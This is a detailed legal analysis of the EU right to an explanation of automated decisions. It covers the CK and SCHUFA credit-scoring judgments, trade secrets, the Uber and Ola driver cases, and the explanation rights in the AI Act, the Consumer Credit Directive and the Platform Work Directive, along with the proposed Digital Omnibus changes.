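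They are right that the Court did not repeat the Advocate General's reference to weighting. But they overstate paragraph 62 by quoting the Court as holding that such information "will be transparent enough". In the official English version, the Vienna court "could" find it so. In this case, the agency had told CK that it gave her data equal weight, and the Court required it to explain why the actual profile was different. It is difficult to see how the agency could do that without saying something about how much its factors counted.

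A counterfactual also lets the controller choose what to disclose. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a company could select the examples that make its decision look best, and that customers and independent observers could not easily detect this without access to the model. The invented lender, for example, could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of €40,000 would have been enough, without mentioning the missed payment that she might have disputed. *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025) also examines whether counterfactuals explain enough.

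Langenbucher and Bauer point out another limit. CK probably faced two automated decisions: the agency's calculation of her score and the operator's refusal of anyone below a certain score. The case concerned only the first. The agency can explain why her score was low, but she may have to ask the operator what score she needed.

### Can anyone check the explanation?

Several critics object that the Court excluded technical information. Metikoš argues that a formula an ordinary customer can't understand could still help a computer scientist examine the system. Langenbucher and Bauer similarly think the Court overlooked experts who could audit a model or help people bring claims. They propose that a neutral body, perhaps a regulator, inspect the model and produce standard explanations for customers.

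The Court may not have excluded as much as they suppose. In paragraph 59 it decided that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, which does not mean that a person can never obtain the formula in addition to one. The Working Party's phrase "not necessarily", which the Court quoted, leaves some room for that. Radtke thinks national courts may have to consider limited disclosure of an algorithm where someone needs it to assess what the controller has said. But the Court defined the right as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation, and a customer who also demanded the formula would have little in the judgment to rely on.

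In a later column, *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) goes further and writes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation, "not a right to an accurate explanation". This is too strong as a statement of the law, because the Court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and an agency that described a different one would not have complied. But his practical point is good. Controllers write their own explanations, have an interest in avoiding blame, and may use models that nobody can explain reliably. CK suspected an error only because a very good score did not fit the refusal of a €10 contract. If the agency had sent her a bad score with a false explanation, she might never have noticed.

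### Do notices have to contain more?

CK had made an access request under Article 15, so the Court did not have to decide what the notice duties in Articles 13 and 14 require. But in paragraph 46 it repeated from *SCHUFA* that the right of access to information about the logic "forms a whole" with those duties. Wachter and colleagues had argued from the three articles' shared wording that an access request yields no more than a notice does. The Court has now decided that Article 15 requires an explanation, so the same wording could support an argument that notices must also contain more than a general overview.

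Radtke argues that notices can stay general. He relies on *Österreichische Post*, an earlier judgment about the recipients of personal data, in which the Court contrasted Article 15 with Articles 13 and 14 because only Article 15 lays down "a genuine right of access". In his view, a request would be pointless if it produced the same abstract description as the notice. A controller can also say more about a decision after making it. Radtke does not discuss paragraph 46, but his reading is compatible with it, since a general notice and a specific answer on request can be parts of one whole.

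Nimród Mike, who teaches at Corvinus University of Budapest, expects more of notices in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026). He describes a 2022 decision in which the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data the bank used for automated credit decisions, such as contact, identification and financial information. The authority found this inadequate under Articles 13 and 14 because the notice should also have described the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. Mike sees the same principle in the 2025 judgment, which he reads as requiring information that people can act on, not just a list of inputs. However, he bases this reading on the Court's conclusions about Article 15, not on the words "forms a whole".

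The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Swedish authority still wanted a system-level explanation from Klarna. A bank, for example, can tell all applicants before they apply that it refuses anyone with two unpaid debts. Notices may therefore have to become more detailed without explaining any individual decision.

The structure of the Court's reasoning also supports a position between the two. The Court derived the requirement to give "all relevant information" about procedure and principles from the wording and context of Article 15(1)(h), and Articles 13 and 14 have the same wording. It derived the right to an explanation of the result from the purpose of letting people contest a decision, which they can do only after the decision has been made. If only the first requirement applies to notices, a bare list of data types is no longer enough, but the sample notice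 for a credit check probably is, since it tells customers what lowers a score and what happens if the score is too low.

Article 14 could still cause difficulty for credit agencies. In paragraph 64 the Court recalled that the article covers personal data that a controller generates itself, and a credit score is an obvious example. When an agency has to notify someone about her score, it may already have calculated it, in which case the timing would not prevent it from explaining the result. The Court did not decide whether the agency would have to include that explanation in the notice or could wait for her to ask.

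## How far can trade secrets keep the logic hidden?

The agency that scored CK claimed in the Austrian courts that a trade secret excused it from telling her more about its method. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, had long made the same argument, and Germany's highest civil court largely accepted it in 2014. The Court of Justice addressed trade secrets in the second part of its 2025 judgment, and the German court returned to them in October 2026.

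### Why companies want secrecy

Competitors might copy a scoring method, and customers might use what they learn about it to raise their scores without becoming more likely to pay.

The weights in a formula normally come from research on past borrowers. If the invented lender published that a missed payment lowers a score by 60 points, a rival could use that figure without doing the research. The rival would still need records to apply it to, and a large agency's records are probably harder to copy than its formula. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

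Gaming a score does more harm with some factors than with others. If people learn that late payments lower a score and start paying on time, the lender gets what it wanted. But SCHUFA also records recent credit activity, such as applications for credit cards. A customer who knew how much an application would lower his score could delay it until his loan came through, without being any better able to repay the loan. Counterfactuals can also tell a dishonest applicant exactly what income to claim next time. Applicants can't manipulate other factors, such as their date of birth, so an agency that won't disclose how much age counts must be worried about competitors or complaints.

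### What the law protects

Directive 2016/943, the EU's law on trade secrets, protects businesses against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes its definition in the judgment on CK's case. Information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and can't readily get it;
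- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A formula that only a few of the agency's analysts can access would probably qualify as a trade secret, but the list of data types in the agency's privacy notice would not, because anyone can read it.

Meeting the directive's definition of a trade secret does not by itself entitle a company to refuse an access request. Under Recital 35 of the directive, the rules on trade secrets should not affect people's right of access to their personal data. The GDPR therefore determines how far a company can rely on a trade secret when it answers a request.

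Recital 63 of the GDPR gives trade secrets some weight, but not enough to justify refusing all information. Article 15(4), which is binding, unlike a recital, provides that the right to obtain a copy of one's data must not adversely affect "the rights and freedoms of others". Read literally, it doesn't apply to the logic involved, because Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about the logic, not to a copy of anything. The Vienna court asked whether Article 15(4) limited that information at all. The Court of Justice did not answer separately. It extended the balancing approach it had already developed for copies to the logic, citing Recital 63 and the principle in Recital 4 that data protection is not an absolute right.

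### The SCHUFA judgment of 2014

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided case VI ZR 156/13 on 28 January 2014, under the data protection act that preceded the GDPR. A lender had refused the claimant a car loan, according to BIIA's *German Supreme Court Credit Scoring Methods Can Be Protected as Trade Secrets*, a report from the credit information industry. SCHUFA had sent the claimant some information but withheld its scoring method, and the court held that the information it had sent was enough.

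According to Blasek's (2025) slides for a German conference, SCHUFA could keep secret the formula, the general values used in it, the weights of its elements and the make-up of the comparison groups. In *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz*, a University of Oldenburg interview about the judgment, the law professor Jürgen Taeger explains that SCHUFA compares a customer's characteristics with the payment history of a group of similar people. A customer who doesn't know which group the agency put him in can't argue that he belongs in another.

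The court also found that no automated decision had been made, because a score that only informed a person's final decision did not count as one. Taeger likewise describes the score as usually just one factor, which most lenders combine with their own data on income, assets or earlier loans. The court's finding weakened the claimant's position considerably, since the 1995 Directive's minimum guarantee of access to the "logic involved" covered only automated decisions.

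The 2014 judgment is now a poor guide to the GDPR. The Court of Justice has since held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Blasek's summary also indicates that the 2014 judgment put secrecy ahead of transparency because the German legislature had intended that result, but in CK's case the Court of Justice held that a national legislature can't decide in advance which should prevail.

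### Who sees the disputed material

In paragraphs 67 to 76 of its judgment in CK's case, the Court of Justice set out one procedure for trade secrets and other people's data. A controller that thinks the information it owes a person is protected must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may have.

| Step | What happens | Who can see the disputed material |
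|---|---|---|
| Request | The person asks about the logic. The controller explains what it can without revealing protected information. | The controller |
| Objection | The controller claims that the rest contains a trade secret or someone else's data, and must submit it to the authority or court. | The controller and the authority or court |
| Balancing | The authority or court weighs the competing interests in the individual case. | The same |
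| Decision | The authority or court allows full or partial disclosure, or none of the disputed material. | The person too, as far as the decision allows |

The controller can still object to disclosure, but it no longer decides whether its objection succeeds. Suppose the invented lender refuses to tell its applicant how much a missed payment counts. It would have to show the authority the figure of 60 points and explain how disclosure would hurt its business. The authority might let it keep the figure secret but require it to tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment. The Court favours giving people their information, wherever possible, in a way that doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. CK, for example, could receive an anonymised version of the expert's list of comparable scores.

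Under paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, people had, "as a rule", no right of access if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state "cannot definitively prescribe the result" of a balancing exercise that EU law requires case by case. Member states may still restrict access by law under Article 23 of the GDPR, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the right.

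The Court did not specify whether controllers must go to the authority on their own initiative or can wait until the person complains, and most will presumably wait.

It is also unclear how CK could argue about material she isn't allowed to see. The Vienna court called this arrangement a "black box" and asked what rights she would have in it, but the Court gave no separate answer. Under the trade secrets directive, a court hearing a lawsuit over stolen secrets may limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, but it must admit at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers. If a national court did the same for access requests, CK's lawyer could examine the formula but would not be free to pass it on. The Court mentioned these rules when setting out the law but did not extend them to access requests.

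### The four SCHUFA judgments of 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four appeals by SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, quotes from the written reasons, which are almost identical in all four cases. SCHUFA won each appeal, but the reasons are much less favourable to it than the result. The judges set aside the rulings of the Higher Regional Court of Dresden where they had gone against SCHUFA, and sent the cases back for a new hearing.

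*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score about him that it had given to its business customers in the previous twelve months. Each entry included the probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of his credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter. He sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

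The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the man's score "most strongly" and to explain how informative the score was. It did not order the agency to disclose the algorithm. The Federal Court of Justice found both parts of this order too vague. It also held that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of how informative a score is, because the right of access does not cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. The man can therefore ask why SCHUFA rated him as it did, but he cannot use the right of access to demand evidence that its ratings are predictive.

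#### What claimants have to prove

SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants. The Federal Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation only if a third party relied decisively on their score in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with them.

That would be very hard for a customer to prove, since he can't see how a bank reaches its decisions, so the judges lowered the burden. According to Pfitzer, the claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. It can't do so just by pointing out that German banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because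 that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

The judges based this presumption on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. They expressly departed from the higher regional courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart, which had demanded more. The presumption seems fair. SCHUFA can't see a bank's files either, but the bank is its customer, so SCHUFA is better placed than a rejected applicant to ask what happened.

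Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires an actual decision. Its June ruling concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to give him information about the logic involved. A lower court dismissed the agency's challenge because companies commonly relied on such scores when deciding whether to let customers pay later. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man. It did not mention a presumption like the German one, so Austrian claimants may have more to prove.

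#### The doubtful "base score"

Each of the German claimants had also received a "base score", 20.22% in the leading case. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to businesses. If that is true, no bank can have relied on it, and the Federal Court of Justice thinks SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The Dresden court now has to establish the facts. A consumer might receive a score with no right to have it explained, and would have to find out which other scores SCHUFA had sent to companies. CK had a similar problem, because the very good score that the agency sent her was not the one that lost her the contract.

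In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Beata Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rule behind it. She argues that the right should let people examine the systems that assess them, but the judges have turned it into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Someone who wants to understand his score before he looks for a flat can't demand a detailed explanation until a landlord has turned him down.

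Her criticism of the effect is sound, but the restriction comes from the GDPR itself, which guarantees this information only for automated decisions with serious effects. The Court of Justice did not go beyond such decisions in CK's case.

#### What SCHUFA would have to explain

The Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's 2023 letters were inadequate if a score decided whether someone got a contract. In them, SCHUFA had listed the types of data and rated each on a scale from two plus signs down to minus signs. The court held that SCHUFA must also explain the criteria behind these ratings, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and any obvious inconsistencies, such as widely differing scores for the same person. SCHUFA does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

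SCHUFA had argued in general terms that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The judges rejected this argument. They held that even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, and that a court or data protection authority has to balance the interests. To keep a particular weight secret, SCHUFA would therefore have to identify it, submit it and explain what harm disclosure would do.

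The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden had reached a similar result on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a consumer with a SCHUFA score of 85.96% had failed to get a loan, and that the court found SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or how they were weighted. The court required the data protection authority to enforce SCHUFA's duty to explain the score.

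SCHUFA's own conduct makes a sweeping claim of secrecy harder to believe. Since spring 2026 it has been moving to a new score based on twelve published criteria, so it can't easily argue that naming them would seriously harm its business. SCHUFA advertises the new score as more transparent, but Hubrig doubts that it is, and vzbv's report covers consumers' complaints about its clarity.

### Weights without the formula

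In 2014 the German court protected the formula, the weights and the comparison groups. Since the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment, a controller has been able to withhold a complex formula without proving that it is a trade secret, because the Court does not regard such a formula as an explanation. Langenbucher and Bauer, on the SAFE Finance Blog, see the judgment as protecting trade secrets as well as access rights. It does have that effect, but the Court's reason, in paragraph 59, was that people would not understand the formula.

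That reason does not apply to the weights. Most people can understand that past defaults count for more than the length of a credit history, and they may need to know this to contest a score. A company that wants to withhold the weights has to rely on trade secrecy, which requires the balancing procedure.

Explaining the weights doesn't always require publishing them. SCHUFA groups its data into about six types, each of which can cover many records, so it could tell a customer that his defaults outweighed everything else without revealing much of its formula. The invented lender has only three factors, so a precise account of their weights would reveal nearly all of its formula. Lenders with the simplest formulas would therefore have to disclose the largest share of them, though such simple formulas are probably not worth much to competitors.

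The German judges were more explicit about weighting than the Court of Justice, which did not mention it as a requirement and suggested that counterfactuals might be enough in CK's case. SCHUFA could argue that it should also be allowed to give counterfactuals instead. But in the leading case, counterfactuals might not have helped the claimant understand why the same bank received such different scores for him, even if they showed what would have raised each one. The Court of Justice had likewise required CK's agency to explain why two results about her differed.

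The view that a formula is not an explanation also complicates the procedure for trade secrets. The Court's second ruling covers protected information that is "to be provided to the data subject". A company could argue that it doesn't have to give the data subject a complex formula, and so need not submit it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority could still obtain the formula, because Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR gives it access to all the information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. A court would have to rely on national rules of evidence to obtain it.

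An authority that has the formula can compare it with what the company told the customer, a check CK could not make herself. The Vienna court had asked whether authorities and courts should make this comparison, but the Court of Justice described their task only as balancing interests. The procedure also begins only when a company claims something is protected. If the company sends a simple but false explanation and makes no such claim, nobody is likely to look at the formula unless the customer becomes suspicious and complains.

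## Which decisions are covered, and do newer laws reach further?

The GDPR guarantees information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is solely automated and has serious effects, so cases involving borrowers, drivers and job applicants all have to meet that condition first. SCHUFA won its German appeals largely because the lower court had not asked whether any company relied on the scores. Courts have interpreted the condition generously since 2023, and three newer EU laws partly avoid it.

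### The conditions in Article 22

In its 2023 credit-scoring judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has serious effects.

The requirement of serious effects excludes most of the decisions computers make about people, such as which film to recommend. In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party listed access to credit, health services, jobs and education as examples of areas where decisions can have serious effects. It thought most targeted advertising would not qualify, but some might, for instance if a company kept showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

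Controllers must give information about the logic of solely automated decisions, but the words "at least in those cases" could leave room for a wider duty. Recital 60 offers some support for one, since it provides that people should be told about profiling and its consequences, whether or not the decision is solely automated. But it doesn't mention the logic, and recitals aren't binding. The Working Party called it good practice to give the same information about other profiling, which implies that it did not think the law required this. The Court of Justice did not have to settle the question in CK's case, because it treated her score as an automated decision. If a bank clerk properly weighs an application and the credit score is one of many documents considered, the applicant has only a weak claim to learn how the score was produced.

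### Decisions with a human signature

The invented lender refuses everyone who scores below 450. It could hire a clerk to confirm each refusal by pressing a button, then argue that a person had made the decision. If that argument succeeded, the lender would still refuse the same people but would no longer owe them information about the logic involved or a way to contest the refusal under Article 22(3).

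Wachter and colleagues had asked the legislators to close this loophole. The legislators didn't, but the Working Party addressed it in its guidelines. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The Working Party also wanted controllers to record in their risk assessments how much humans are involved, and at what stage.

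The clerk with the button clearly fails this test. A clerk who overrules the computer in two cases out of a hundred is harder to judge, since he could be a careful reviewer of a good system or a bored reviewer of a bad one. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long he spends on each file, what he can see besides the score, and whether his manager minds when he disagrees with it. Only the lender has this information, so the applicant mostly has to rely on the lender to tell her whether a decision was automated, and the lender has an interest in saying it wasn't.

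### Scores that other companies act on

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

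On this view nobody owed OQ an explanation. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, performs or ends a contract with the person. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning and reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. It also relied on a finding by the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

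The judgment also settled that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions outside the listed exceptions, rather than merely letting people object to them. A person is therefore protected without having to invoke the right.

The Court did not define "draws strongly". Refusing almost every applicant with a poor score is enough, but the judgment leaves open whether refusing half of them would be. It also makes a score's legal status depend on what another company later does with it. When an agency sends someone a notice under Article 14, it may not know whether any customer will rely on that person's score. The agency's safest course is probably to treat every score it sells for decisions about contracts as an automated decision.

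After this ruling, a bank clerk's involvement protects the credit agency much less. If the clerk follows the score nearly every time, the agency has made the decision and must explain it. The same reasoning should apply to other businesses that sell assessments, such as firms that screen tenants or rank job applicants, although the Court ruled only on credit scores.

### Drivers for Uber and Ola

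The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already interpreted Article 22 broadly in three judgments of 4 April 2023. Drivers, mostly from the UK, had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for their data and for information about automated decisions. A drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them.

In 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam had given the drivers only part of what they wanted. It accepted that Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares had some influence on drivers' work, but did not think the effect was serious enough for Article 22. The Court of Appeal disagreed, since these systems help determine how much a driver earns. It found that the following were automated decisions:

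- how Uber assigned rides and calculated fares;
- how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud;
- how Ola used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles when it allocated work.

Uber said its staff had reviewed the suspected frauds before it deactivated any drivers. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The court was right to put this burden on Uber, because only the company can show what its reviewers did.

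The court ordered both companies to tell the drivers which factors were behind the decisions and how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the decisions and challenge them. It did not order either company to hand over its algorithm, but it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the required information. In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber had still not properly explained the deactivation of two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

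The judgments came almost two years before the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation in CK's case, and they were more definite about weights than its ruling.

### The 2026 fine against Uber

French Uber drivers complained to a regulator instead of suing. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took their complaint to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the Dutch authority's decision was dated 17 August 2026 and that the fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

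Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these decisions were automated because humans took no part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers, who can't earn money through the platform while their accounts are blocked. The Dutch authority therefore didn't have to judge whether a reviewer's role was meaningful, as the Court of Appeal had to. Its fine shows that full automation can be expensive, but gives little guidance to companies that involve an employee in the decision.

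The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little. The EDPB's one-sentence summary of this finding is that Uber "did not sufficiently inform drivers about automatic decision-making". In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) writes in one passage that Uber failed to explain adequately how it took the decisions, and in another that it failed to tell drivers adequately that it was using automated decisions at all.

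A notice that omits the existence of automated decisions is incomplete on any reading of Article 13, including the "meaningful overview" reading. The harder question of how much detail the article requires would arise if a notice disclosed the decisions but explained the method badly. Rijo adds that, in the regulator's view, Uber could not meet its duty just by notifying a driver that it had deactivated his account. That seems right, since such a message arrives after the decision and contains nothing about the logic behind it.

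It is also unclear how much of the fine was for the poor notices, because the authority's published summary does not divide the sum between the two breaches. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in December 2023, which the CNIL describes as a penalty for failing to inform drivers. The automated deactivations probably account for most of the €824,990,000 fine. Rijo calculates that this fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

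### Three newer rights to an explanation

Since 2023 the EU has adopted three laws that expressly give people a right to an explanation. None of them requires the decision to be solely automated, so the right still applies when a clerk signs off on the decision.

| Law | When the right applies | Who must explain | What the person receives | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. | The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, but arguably 2 December 2027 |
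| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18(8) | An assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. | The lender | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; also a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), Article 11 | An automated system takes or supports a decision about someone who works through a digital platform. | The platform | An explanation in plain language and a contact person; written reasons for serious decisions; a review on request | 2 December 2026, the deadline for national laws |

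The last two laws are directives, which member states must turn into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a borrower or driver there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

#### Consumer credit

The word "involves" makes Article 18(8) much wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. If the invented lender used its formula and then let a clerk make the final decision, the applicant could still ask for an explanation of the assessment. When a lender rejects an application, the directive also requires it to tell the applicant, without being asked, that the assessment used automated processing and that she can have a human assess the application. She will then know that she can ask for an explanation, though she still has to request it.

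The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It probably would not have helped CK, because its definition of a credit agreement excludes continuing services that customers pay for in instalments while they receive them, such as an ordinary phone contract. A customer who also buys a handset and pays for it later might be covered.

Article 18(8) also places the duty on the lender, even where an agency calculated the score. OQ's lender didn't know the agency's method, so it could not have explained it. Lenders that buy scores will need contracts that require the agency to supply enough information to pass on.

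#### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. A driver can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, even if the decision had no serious effects. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes his account, or refuses to pay him, it must give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, even if he doesn't ask. He can also ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

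Under Article 10 of the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A platform that copied Uber's earlier practice would violate it even if it explained every deactivation perfectly.

Article 9 of the directive also regulates notices, requiring platforms to tell workers which main parameters their systems take into account and how important each one is relative to the others. The GDPR's provisions on notices don't mention relative importance. This somewhat supports the view that a GDPR notice can be more general, although a directive adopted in 2024 is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2016.

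#### The AI Act

Article 86 covers more areas of life than the two directives. The high-risk systems it covers include those that sort job applications, grade students, assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or decide on public benefits. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision, not just the computer's part. If a recruiter rejects someone partly because of a computer ranking and partly because of an interview, the explanation should mention both. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, by contrast, gives access only to the logic of the automated part.

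The right in Article 86 applies only to AI systems, and a fixed formula with three factors, like the invented lender's, may not count as one. A bank that buys a finished score from an agency could argue that it doesn't use the agency's system and so isn't a deployer. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Because the Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 broadly in CK's case, Article 86 will probably matter most for decisions in which a human plays a real part.

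Article 86's start date became uncertain in June 2026, when the EU amended the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise behind the amendments delayed certain obligations until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, the list Article 86 refers to. The stated reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

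Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, in a different chapter from the obligations for high-risk systems. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An organisation could argue that a system can't count as high-risk before the rules on classifying such systems apply, and the Commission's original proposal would have delayed those rules as well. The literal reading seems to me to fit the text slightly better, but it is too uncertain to base a lawsuit on.

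Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. The delay appears to postpone this duty too, since it is one of the obligations for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, someone might have a right to an explanation under Article 86 without anyone having to tell them that an AI system was involved.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

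The June amendments were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that supporters say the package would save €5 billion by 2029.

#### Easier automated decisions

The Commission proposed to replace the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the new text, a controller could take such decisions only in the three situations the article already lists.

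AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban. The change of wording may matter less than AK Europa suggests, because the Court of Justice already reads the existing right as a prohibition with exceptions, and the proposed wording, which permits automated decisions "only" in three situations, is also a prohibition.

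Another amendment, to the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, would make more difference. The Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly, so an operator that could just as well have a clerk check applications might not qualify. For legal certainty, the Commission proposed that a decision could be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The operator in CK's case could then have relied on the exception much more easily.

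The proposal would not directly reduce what people can learn about automated decisions. Controllers would still have to disclose the logic, and people could still contest the result. It might also give companies less reason to add a token human reviewer, since they could lawfully automate more decisions. The drawback is that more people would be subject to automated decisions.

The member states were sceptical, and an early Council text appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and in *The Digital Omnibus* it called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. But the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), again dealt with Article 22 and with the meaning of "necessary" for a contract.

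The Council of the EU announced its final position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's position on personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents but does not mention Article 22, so it is uncertain how much of the Commission's rewrite the member states now accept.

#### Fewer notices for small businesses

Under Article 13, organizations don't have to give people information they already have. The Commission wanted to extend this exemption to simple relationships in which the customer can be expected to know who is using her data and why. The June draft gives the examples of a craftsman and his clients, and a sports club managing its membership.

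AK Europa fears that with less information, people will find it harder to use their rights. The risk seems small for automated decisions, because the exemption would not apply to a controller that takes decisions under Article 22(1), and a credit agency or large lender would handle too much data to qualify anyway. The required content of a notice about automated decisions would stay the same. The June draft also mentions layered notices, which the Working Party had already recommended, as a way to balance completeness and readability.

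#### More reasons to refuse a request

The Omnibus would keep the wording of Article 15 but amend Article 12(5), which lets a controller charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission proposed letting controllers also refuse an access request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A controller would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive.

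Supporters are concerned about real abuses. The Council of the EU's June draft describes people who try to provoke a refusal so they can claim compensation, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A small business may find it cheaper to pay such a person than to answer the request.

But honest applicants also have other purposes. OQ wanted a loan, CK wanted a phone contract and the drivers wanted their work back. The Court of Justice has held that the information about automated decisions exists mainly so that people can contest them, which should protect a request made to contest a decision. A driver who plans to sue for lost earnings would be easier to accuse of abuse. If the controller needed only reasonable grounds for suspecting abuse to refuse the request, the driver might have to go to court before receiving any explanation.

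In *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, a Council of the EU note of 11 June 2026, the Cypriot presidency argued against such a low standard of proof. It thought the change would affect how people exercise their rights, did not match recent case law and could lead to different practices among controllers. This is a stronger objection than a general complaint about deregulation, because the presidency accepts that abuse occurs and disputes only who has to prove it.

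#### The negotiations

The Commission says it does not intend to weaken protection. According to White, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the Council's position would reduce compliance costs and help competitiveness and innovation. Some governments wanted more simplification. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), Denmark said it could accept each change to the Commission's proposal on its own but complained that together they left little simplification.

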